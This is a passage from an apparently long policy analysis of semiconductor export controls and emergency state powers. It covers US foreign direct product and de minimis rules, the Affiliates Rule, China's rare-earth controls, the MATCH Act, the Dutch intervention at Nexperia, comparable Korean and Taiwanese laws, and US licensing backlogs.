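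1. **Type of machine.** The rule covers only listed kinds of equipment, including certain machines for lithography, etching and deposition. Assume that this one matches an entry.
2. **Link to the United States.** The company did not use American technology to build the machine. But the rule also covers equipment containing a chip from a plant that depends on American technology. American firms supply so much of the world's chipmaking equipment that nearly every foundry qualifies. The controller chip is enough.
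3. **Destination.** The company knows that the machine is going to China, which the rule covers.
4. **Exemptions.** The rule exempts exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. South Korea is not one of them, so the company needs an American licence.
5. **Application.** BIS would normally refuse it.

A Korean company would therefore need a US licence to sell China a machine with no American parts. A competitor shipping an identical machine from Japan would be exempt at step 4 and would need only any licence Japan required.

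The exemptions reflect diplomacy more than technology. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own equipment lists in 2023, so BIS could leave those governments to regulate their own companies. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel had no exemption. The exemptions gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls, but they also meant that the United States treated South Korea, a treaty ally, less favourably than Hungary.

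BIS added a second rule, covering a wider range of tools, for equipment going to companies it marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. In the same package of rules, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, including memory that SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, and exempted no allied country from this restriction.

The package took effect on 2 December 2024, the day BIS released it, but companies did not have to comply with the new direct product rules and the memory controls until 31 December, 29 days later. On 3 December, a day after the release, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the American controls.

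### The de minimis rule

The United States can also control a foreign product because of the American parts inside it. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made item if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value:

American share = value of controlled US content ÷ price of the finished item × 100.

Only American content that would itself need a licence for the destination counts toward the threshold, which is 25 percent of the product's value for most countries, including China, and 10 percent for a few under heavy sanctions. If a $10 million machine contains $2 million of controlled American parts, they make up 20 percent of its value, so its maker can generally sell it to China without an American licence. With $3 million, the share would be 30 percent and the maker would need one.

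The two rules are independent, so an item can fall below the de minimis threshold and still need a licence under a foreign direct product rule. The de minimis rule depends on what the product contains, while the foreign direct product rule depends mainly on how it was made. A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by replacing American parts with foreign ones, but the product may still need a licence under the foreign direct product rule, because a replacement chip from Taiwan or South Korea probably came from a plant that uses many American tools.

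During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine from ASML that fell below the 25 percent threshold, so the United States had no legal power over it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had to persuade the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The Dutch licence lapsed and ASML never delivered the machine.

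In October 2023, BIS set the threshold at zero for certain immersion lithography machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. ASML therefore needed American licences for two older models until the Dutch government listed them in September 2024. The December 2024 package applied a zero threshold more widely, to listed equipment containing even one American-made chip, again with exemptions for the 33 countries.

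This conditional form is less intrusive than a permanent American claim over Dutch machines. The United States controlled the sales only until the Netherlands did, so the Dutch government could end the American requirement at any time by imposing its own controls. It did so in less than a year, though by then the Dutch had little trade left to lose.

### The Entity List and its subsidiaries

The Entity List is the main American tool for restricting exports to particular buyers, including dangerous ones that controls on a product can miss. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on it. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS listed Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

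An ordinary Entity List entry applies only to items already subject to the EAR. To reach goods made abroad with American tools, BIS adds a footnote to the company's entry that links the company to one of the foreign direct product rules. Huawei's entry has such a footnote, which is why TSMC could not keep supplying it.

For most of the list's history, a listing also did not cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up or buy another firm and order through it until BIS noticed and listed that firm too. BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, an interim final rule that took effect on its release on 29 September 2025, a day before it was published in the Federal Register (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*, 2025).

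Under the 50% Rule, a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if together they own at least 50 percent of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For example, the rule covers a subsidiary if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent (The National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). A listed company that owns 49 percent but appoints the whole board does not trigger the rule, because only ownership counts. The rule does not apply to companies based in the United States.

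The rule also extends controls on foreign-made goods to subsidiaries of listed companies. If any listed owner is subject to a foreign direct product rule, the subsidiary is too, even when that owner has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out or apply for a licence.

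This shifts much of the work from BIS to exporters. BIS no longer has to find and list every subsidiary, and a listed company gains little by creating new ones. But the official list no longer includes everyone exporters must avoid. A small manufacturer may struggle to trace the owners of a private company in Shenzhen, and could break the law by missing a minority shareholder.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls. The suspension began on 10 November and was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 24 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that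 BIS did not issue the rule extending the suspension until 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end. The Affiliates Rule was therefore still suspended in early December 2026.

BIS did not change the rule's text, and the restrictions will return after 10 January 2027 unless it acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that BIS issued the extension without prior notice or comment and has still not considered the comments it received on the original rule. ECRA's exemption from ordinary procedure thus lets BIS suspend a control as quickly as it can impose one. That flexibility burdens exporters, who have to keep an ownership-screening system ready for a rule that may never return.

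### China's rules on foreign goods

China built the legal basis for similar controls over four years. Its Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. Besides the broad catch-all for threats to national security and interests, the law lets officials put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years, after which they must review the control. It also makes foreign companies liable for violations outside China and allows countermeasures against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China.

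China's export control law did not say clearly when foreign-made products were subject to Chinese export controls. The State Council, China's cabinet, settled this in a regulation on dual-use items that took effect on 1 December 2024. It allows the Ministry of Commerce to apply Chinese rules to goods made abroad that contain specified Chinese items or were made with specified Chinese technology. The first power resembles the American de minimis rule, and the second resembles the foreign direct product rule. The ministry can choose the items and the threshold by announcement, without a new law or regulation each time.

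China's most useful bottleneck is rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies refine most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The requirement took effect the same day and applied to every destination.

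On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS released the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on five more rare earths, including holmium and erbium, and on the machinery and materials for processing them, as O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) describes. It also claimed control over certain goods that foreign companies made and sold outside China. A foreign seller would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* also reports this threshold.

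For a $10 million product of a kind covered by China's rule, $10,000 of Chinese material would be enough to trigger the rule. Under the ordinary American threshold, a sale of that product to China would require a license only if it contained more than $2.5 million of controlled American content. China's threshold was therefore 250 times lower, although the American threshold for chipmaking equipment is stricter, at zero.

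Officials wrote the October rules with advanced chips and AI in mind. They would have reviewed licence applications case by case if the end use was making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, building the equipment to make them, or developing AI with potential military uses. They also planned to refuse most licences for companies on China's restricted lists and their subsidiaries, which they would have identified with the same 50 percent ownership test that BIS had just adopted.

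The claim over foreign-made goods never took effect. China had set it to start on 1 December 2025, 53 days after the announcement. After the announcement, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. China suspended the October package on 7 November 2025, initially until 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date the American suspension also ends, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

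China's suspension under the truce covers six announcements from October 2025 but not the rules of April 2025, so exporters still need licences for the first seven rare earths. China has separately suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, most recently until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements remain for those minerals, as does a ban on sales to the American military.

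The table compares how quickly these controls took effect.

| Control | Announced | Binding on companies | Delay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, three chip chemicals | 1 July 2019 | 4 July 2019 | 3 days | Lifted in March 2023 |
| US, equipment made abroad | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 29 days | In force |
| China, seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | 4 April 2025 | None | In force |
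| US, Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | None | Suspended |
| China, foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | 9 October 2025 | Due 1 December 2025 | 53 days (planned) | Suspended before it began |

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would put a deadline on the exemptions for allied equipment. The bill is mainly meant to make Dutch and Japanese controls as strict as American ones, particularly on servicing. American toolmakers may not maintain machines in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

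The bill would stop sales of immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China. It would also restrict sales and servicing to the facilities of five companies (SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong) and their subsidiaries. Because the statute would name these companies, BIS could not remove them from the restrictions or start approving most licences.

Under the Senate version, the administration would first negotiate with allies. It would have 150 days after enactment, with a possible 90-day extension, to determine whether they had adopted comparable controls (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to control the foreign equipment itself. Amuse on X reports that the House version allows 240 days and bars the administration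 from using its waiver to accept weaker allied rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 36 to 8.

In November 2026, three Republican committee chairmen called for adding the bill to the annual defence bill, and a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its lead sponsors, expected it to be added. The bill had not become law by 5 December. If it became law at the end of the year, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended deadline in late August.

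#### The allies' response

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since June. In November its foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing that the Dutch wanted to stop the bill from passing. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised POLITICO's reporting. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced that he would appeal directly to Congress, The Hague Insider reported on 5 December in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

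The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the member states had effective controls and that there was "no leakage". This does not address the main complaint of the bill's supporters, which is about servicing that Dutch and Japanese law allows. That servicing could continue even if both countries enforced their present rules perfectly.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Dassen also argues that the bill would push China to develop competing machines faster, and ASML's previous chief executive made a similar argument in 2023. A servicing ban would at least give Chinese chipmakers a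 stronger reason to accept inferior domestic tools.

The servicing ban would probably matter more than the sales ban. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but that Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If these estimates are right, a sales ban alone would have little effect before about 2030, while a servicing ban would also affect machines already in China. Chinese factories could stockpile some spare parts during the 150 to 240 days of negotiation, but not the engineers' work.

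### When reach abroad is worth the cost

Speed is one argument for controlling foreign-made goods directly. The first matching Dutch rule took effect 329 days after the American chip controls of October 2022, while BIS can make a foreign direct product rule binding on the day of its release. Such a rule also stops foreign companies from taking over sales that American firms must give up, which makes controls easier for those firms to accept.

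The MATCH Act would not let the United States impose controls any faster. BIS wrote the exemptions for allied equipment into its own regulations and could remove them in a day under ECRA. Amuse on X therefore argues that the president already has most of the power the bill would provide, and would lose room to bargain. Supporters can reply that the president has too much room to bargain, since the administration traded away the Affiliates Rule within six weeks and a control written into statute would have been much harder to trade. But a mistake in a statute is also harder to correct than one in a regulation, and BIS has often had to correct its chip rules.

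Foreign companies can respond to American export controls by removing American parts from their products. European satellite makers did this after the United States tightened its controls in 1999, and Thales Alenia Space sold satellites to Chinese operators on the basis that they contained no controlled American parts. Chipmaking equipment is harder to redesign. ASML gets the light sources for its EUV machines from its subsidiary in San Diego, and it is hardly possible today to build a machine without chips from plants that use American tools. But if every American tool in a foundry brings the foundry's products under American law, foundries and their customers have a reason to prefer Japanese or European tools. If they gradually switch, later American rules will cover fewer goods.

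Friction with allies also makes these controls harder to enforce, because American officials cannot inspect a factory in Veldhoven or seize documents in Tokyo without local help. They can threaten to cut a foreign company off from American parts and customers, which will usually make a large firm like ASML comply. But finding evasion by smaller firms depends on help from their governments, which may cooperate less if they consider the American rule illegitimate.

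China's retaliation has been the most serious drawback of these controls so far. China banned mineral exports within a day of the December 2024 equipment rules and expanded its rare-earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule. The Affiliates Rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. After the Dutch government intervened in the company, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips. American officials kept the equipment rules but suspended the Affiliates Rule. One difference is that the equipment rules covered a narrow group of tools that China could hardly obtain elsewhere, while the Affiliates Rule applied to thousands of companies and almost every kind of product that American suppliers could be restricted from selling. The timing also mattered, since the administration was negotiating a wider trade deal in 2025.

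With only two cases, it is hard to be sure which difference decided the outcome, but the comparison supports using this power for a few bottleneck technologies. The October 2023 lithography rule adds a useful limit, because the American requirement ended once the Netherlands controlled the machines itself. The MATCH Act follows a similar principle, but it would let American officials judge whether an ally's controls were strict enough, which is a large part of the Dutch government's objection.

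## Emergency powers over companies that hold key technology

An export control applies when goods or knowledge are about to leave the country. The owner of a company can shift its technology abroad through earlier decisions, such as dismissing engineers, transferring patents to a foreign affiliate, buying from a sister company or closing a factory. Most of these steps need no export licence, especially if the technology is not on a control list. A national control under Article 9 of the EU regulation could block the export of a machine, but it could not stop the owner from closing a factory. Investment screening usually comes too early, because it examines the purchase of a company and not what the owner does with it years later.

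In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law for the first time to intervene at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, phones and solar panels, not AI chips, so this was not an AI control. But the case is a legal precedent, and a minister could use the same law on a Dutch company that holds a bottleneck technology.

### The Goods Availability Act

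The act lets a minister tell whoever holds a good what they may do with it. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the original text in the official gazette, defines goods to include intangible property, so the act covers patents as well as machines. A minister can forbid the holder to alter a good, move it or use it differently without written permission, even if the good is outside the Netherlands. A general order must appear in the government's newspaper, but an order to one company only has to reach that company, so the only legal delay is the time it takes to deliver it.

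The 1952 text also requires the state to compensate holders for damage that an order causes them. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, a special commission sets it. If a company disobeys an order, the minister can have the breach undone at the company's expense.

The act originally applied only during war, the threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances. Parliament has since amended it, and Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the current test as securing goods "in preparation for emergencies". This test is looser, since a government can prepare for an emergency at any time. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the act contains no further criteria, which seems to leave the minister considerable discretion.

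Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later asked which emergency had justified the order to Nexperia. One member also asked the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, for the objective criteria behind it. His reply, *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025), describes what the company's chief executive had done but gives no general test.

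### The order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia used to be part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. From late 2023, Nexperia and the economics ministry held voluntary talks about reducing the security concerns that this ownership raised.

On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, according to the official timeline in Karremans's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled that entity and owned most of it. There were also advanced plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once the transfer had gone far enough. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to act, and he issued the binding order on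 30 September, 12 days after the first reports.

The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or personnel for up to a year. Baker McKenzie explains that the company needed the government's approval to relocate parts of its operations or dismiss executives. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European enterprise, or Europe's supply of its chips. Ordinary production and exports could continue. Nexperia could challenge the order in court, but a challenge would not suspend it.

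Karremans gave economic grounds for the order. In Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, he wrote that Zhang's actions threatened the company's survival, and with it the technological knowledge and production capacity that Europe's car, electronics and defence industries needed. He did not claim in the letter that Nexperia's chips were dangerous in Chinese hands. The order was meant to keep technology at home rather than to deny it to others, which is the purpose of an export control.

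Many people suspected American pressure because Karremans acted one day after BIS released the Affiliates Rule, which extended Wingtech's Entity List restrictions to Nexperia. Karremans denied consulting any country beforehand. The timeline partly supports his denial, since the decision in principle came four days before the American rule. But the rule was clearly part of the background. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, reports that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as fully Dutch and escape the new restrictions.

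### The court acts separately

On 1 October, a day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that specialises in company disputes, to open an inquiry into the company's management. The court provisionally suspended Zhang the next day. After a hearing on 6 and 7 October, it kept the suspension in place, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

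The court relied on company law, which requires well-founded reasons to doubt that a company is being properly run. It cited conflicts of interest and broken promises to the ministry. According to Taylor Wessing, one concern was that Nexperia had placed very large orders for silicon wafers with a struggling Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake. Zhang denies the allegations and is demanding €8 billion in damages from the Dutch government, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports.

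The two proceedings were legally separate, but the state joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests. Wingtech appealed on 26 November, partly because of the state's role, according to Just Auto.

### China's response

On 4 October, four days after the order, Chinese officials told the Dutch government that an export control aimed specifically at Nexperia would take effect that day. The control required Nexperia's Chinese sites to have a licence to deliver chips to customers. It was much the same instrument as an American "is informed" letter.

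The measure hurt because Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, then ship them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, package them and test them. The Malaysian and Philippine plants kept working normally, but they could not replace the Chinese plant in Dongguan. Carmakers ran short of chips, and some customers had to halt production.

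Karremans expected the order to be sensitive in China and informed Beijing almost immediately to avoid a surprise. The government had not planned to make the order public, but announced it on 12 October after others had disclosed it. Parliament received its first explanation two days later, ten days after China had imposed its control. Karremans defended the secrecy by saying that the feared transfers would have become more likely if more people had known beforehand.

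In the lower house's debate (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*), Laurens Dassen of the small pro-European party Volt accepted the need to intervene but argued that the minister, Karremans, should at least have telephoned European colleagues. Claire Martens-America of the liberal VVD compared this to asking the neighbours for permission before letting the fire engine come. Karremans did inform Germany and Britain on the day of the order, because the order also had to take effect in the factories there.

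The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed that the exports would resume, and China began granting exemptions. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. In a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs gave three reasons: China appeared to be approving exports, Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the transfers, and the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

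### A company in two halves

Nexperia remained divided after the order was suspended. In October 2025 its Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation and left its measures in force. Its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, mentions signs that Zhang had responded to coming American sanctions by changing the company's strategy without internal consultation. Zhang had also restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. The court stressed that Wingtech's subsidiary still owned the shares and had lost its majority of votes only temporarily. It also said that it had not judged whether the minister was right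 to intervene.

In May, Wingtech went to court in China, claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia, two related companies and three executives. It accused the executives of helping to enforce discriminatory Dutch measures. In August, a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The freeze covers the Dutch side's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Nobody can sell or restructure those stakes before then without the court's approval, which makes it much harder to settle the dispute by dividing the company.

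Both sides escalated the dispute in November. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese company from using a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights. Nexperia also sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese business for damages, which it puts at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that in the same week Wingtech disclosed another order from Dongguan barring six parties from selling shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries or disposing of certain intellectual property (*Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

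On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* adds that the court forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). A company with staff in both countries may therefore be unable to obey the courts of both.

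A day later, the court-appointed director and administrator said they would ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, as Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026) reported. Wingtech had already rejected a plan that would have left it with the Chinese operations and only a minority stake in the rest. It called the managers' conduct expropriation.

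### What the order achieved

Karremans maintains that without the order, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. The factories are still there, and the court found enough wrong with Zhang's conduct to make the danger credible. But it is hard to say how much the order helped keep them in Europe, because the court removed Zhang two days later. Pieter Grinwis, of the Christian Union, asked in the debate why the minister had kept the order for weeks after that. Karremans answered that the court protects the interests of the company, which may differ from the public interest in having chip production in Europe. The distinction is fair, since even an honest manager could close a European factory because production is cheaper in China.

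The order would probably have been weaker without the court. A Dutch minister can influence a plant in Dongguan only through the head office's control over its subsidiaries, and Karremans acknowledged that this depends heavily on the board's cooperation. The court's measures secured that cooperation but could not force the Chinese managers to follow the board's instructions.

The greatest harm was to Europe's supply of simple chips, which the government had acted to secure. Its action led to a shortage within days. In October 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *When the chips are down* warned that the intervention might produce the result it was meant to prevent. The warning was partly right. The worst shortage eased after both governments backed down, but in July 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive still expected the main bottlenecks to last until around the end of the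 year, according to IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026).

The longer-term aim was to keep Europe and China dependent on each other. As long as Europe makes the wafers and China packages them, neither can cut off the other without harming itself. This dependence has weakened since the order. Nexperia's Chinese business has been approving domestic wafer suppliers, while the Dutch side has been expanding its supply chain elsewhere. Europe kept its factories but lost some of its control over the Chinese plant. It might have lost both under Zhang's plan, but the Dutch government can't prove that.

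### Laws made for the purpose

South Korea and Taiwan have standing laws to prevent the loss of key technologies, and these laws name the technologies in advance. The table compares their main provisions with those of the Dutch act.

| | Netherlands | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Goods Availability Act | Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology | National Security Act |
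| Trigger | Minister considers an order necessary to keep goods available in an emergency | Export or foreign takeover involving a "national core technology" | Stealing or leaking trade secrets in a listed core technology for a foreign party or for use abroad |
| Review period | None | Normally 45 days for an approval, not counting technical examination | None, because it is a criminal ban |
| Penalty for a deliberate breach | Up to 2 years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders (1952 text) | At least 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won for a leak abroad | 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million if done for a foreign party |

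#### South Korea

Under the Korean act, which dates from 2006, the industry minister designates national core technologies, including advanced processes for making memory chips. A holder that developed its technology with state research money needs approval before it exports the technology or sells itself to a foreign buyer. Other holders must report such plans in advance, and the minister can stop any that threaten national security. The minister can also order a company to reverse a transfer made without permission.

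The takeover rule addresses the problem in the Nexperia case before a sale closes. In March 2021 the chipmaker Magnachip, which had its factory and most of its engineers in South Korea, agreed to a $1.4 billion sale to the Chinese investment firm Wise Road Capital. In June the ministry told Magnachip that its technology for chips that control OLED screens was national core technology and that the sale needed approval. The American investment committee CFIUS also objected, and the parties abandoned the deal in December. The Korean government never had to make a final decision, but it was able to hold up the sale while the old shareholders still owned the company. The Dutch government had to act almost six years after Wingtech took over Nexperia, when the new owner had contracts, managers and a Chinese plant it could use to resist.

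#### Taiwan

Taiwan added its ban on stealing core technologies to the National Security Act in 2022 and published the first list of these technologies in December 2023. The list includes processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under these provisions over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for a Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker. The law therefore applies even when the technology goes to a company from a friendly country.

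A separate law on relations with China covers companies and workers. Taiwanese companies need permission to invest in China, and the government has used this requirement to keep their chip factories there less advanced than those in Taiwan. TSMC applied in December 2015 to build a factory in Nanjing and got permission about two months later. Chinese companies need permission to do business in Taiwan, and people who break this rule face up to three years in prison. In March 2025, investigators accused SMIC of recruiting Taiwanese engineers through a company that posed as an investor from Samoa.

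Taiwan does not generally forbid its citizens to work for a Chinese chipmaker. People who work on core technologies with enough government funding need approval to travel to China, and this requirement can last for up to three years after they leave the job. Other engineers may go if they take no trade secrets, so Taiwan's rules, like the American deemed export rule, do not stop them from taking their unwritten experience with them.

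### An old general power or a new specific one

The old Dutch law was useful because the government could apply it at once, without a list of covered technologies. A list like South Korea's or Taiwan's would probably not have helped in the Nexperia case, because such lists cover advanced technologies, and Nexperia's chips are old and simple. The chips became important because so many factories depended on them. The law also covered decisions that involve no export or theft, such as closing a research site.

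But this breadth made the order harder to defend. Karremans promised parliament that the government would use the act only when other legal means were insufficient. The act does not contain that limit, so a later minister could ignore it. Foreign investors cannot tell from the act which companies are at risk or what they must do to avoid an order. This could make them less willing to invest in the companies the government wants to strengthen.

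Parliament could keep the speed and write the limits into law. The law might let the government act only if a company is about to move production or knowledge on which essential industries depend, the move would be hard to reverse, and no milder power would stop it. The law would not need to list technologies. The Netherlands is preparing a narrower law for another purpose, which would let the government make some companies produce for the armed forces in an emergency, according to NL Times' *New law will let Dutch gov’t force companies to produce for defense* (2026).

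Notice to the owner is the hardest part to design. If the government warns an owner and then waits 45 days, as in a Korean review, the owner can use that time to transfer the patents and the money. A freeze should therefore come first, and the owner's hearing soon after. Courts can work this quickly: the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang within a day or so of the directors' request and heard the parties within a week. A new law could let a ministerial order lapse after, say, fourteen days unless a court confirmed it, and require the minister to inform a parliamentary committee in confidence on the first day.

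The old act already has rules on compensation, but they are better suited to requisitioned goods, such as a lorry, than to a frozen company. Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, mostly because they were inside Nexperia entities that the auditor could not access. It would be very hard to determine how much of this was due to the minister's order, the court, or the Chinese managers' break with the Nijmegen head office. A new law could settle in advance whether the state pays only for losses caused directly by its order, and whether an owner whose misconduct led to the order can claim any compensation.

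Better drafting would probably not have prevented China's retaliation, which began before a court could have reviewed the order under any statute. A government that plans to use such a power needs to know beforehand which of the company's plants are abroad and how long customers could manage without those plants' output.

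## Licensing, enforcement and the end of a control

A government can impose a licence requirement in a day, but officials then have to decide the applications. Exporters are not allowed to ship while they wait, so slow licensing temporarily bans even the sales that officials would eventually approve. BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. In early 2026, many chip companies reported waits of more than six months.

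### How officials decide an application

Section 4815 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to involve other agencies, decide "in an expeditious manner" and tell applicants why it refused them. Congress added, in a non-binding "sense of Congress" clause, that decisions should generally take no more than 30 days.

The binding deadlines are in the EAR, and CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the steps. BIS has nine days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interdepartmental Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Within 90 days of receiving the application, BIS must either resolve it or refer it to the president. Days are excluded from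 the count only in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

Each control also has a review policy, which is the starting point for officials' licensing decisions. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must show why its sale deserves an exception, while officials need a reason to refuse under a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way, so exporters have little idea what to expect.

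BIS rarely denies licence applications. In fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 and denied 2 percent, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS approved 85 percent, and the rest presumably ended without a decision. For most applicants, then, the main burden of needing a licence was the delay.

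### A growing queue

BIS processed only 30,500 applications in 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Multiplying the number of applications processed per day by the average wait gives a rough idea of how many were pending at any one time:

2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 4,000 applications

2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,200 applications

The queue thus grew by nearly a third while BIS processed a fifth fewer cases. The real backlog was probably larger, because the average presumably leaves out applications BIS had not finished.

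Exporters of advanced technology report much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 companies between January and March 2026, and 56 percent of those that answered the question reported an average wait of more than 180 days. Another 22 percent said their reviews stayed within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for companies whose main markets included China and 135 days for the others. Industry associations distributed the survey, and companies with complaints had more reason to reply, so the figures probably overstate the typical delay. But the US-China Business Council (2026) also found applications pending for one to two years. Most companies in its survey said comparable licences used to take one to three months.

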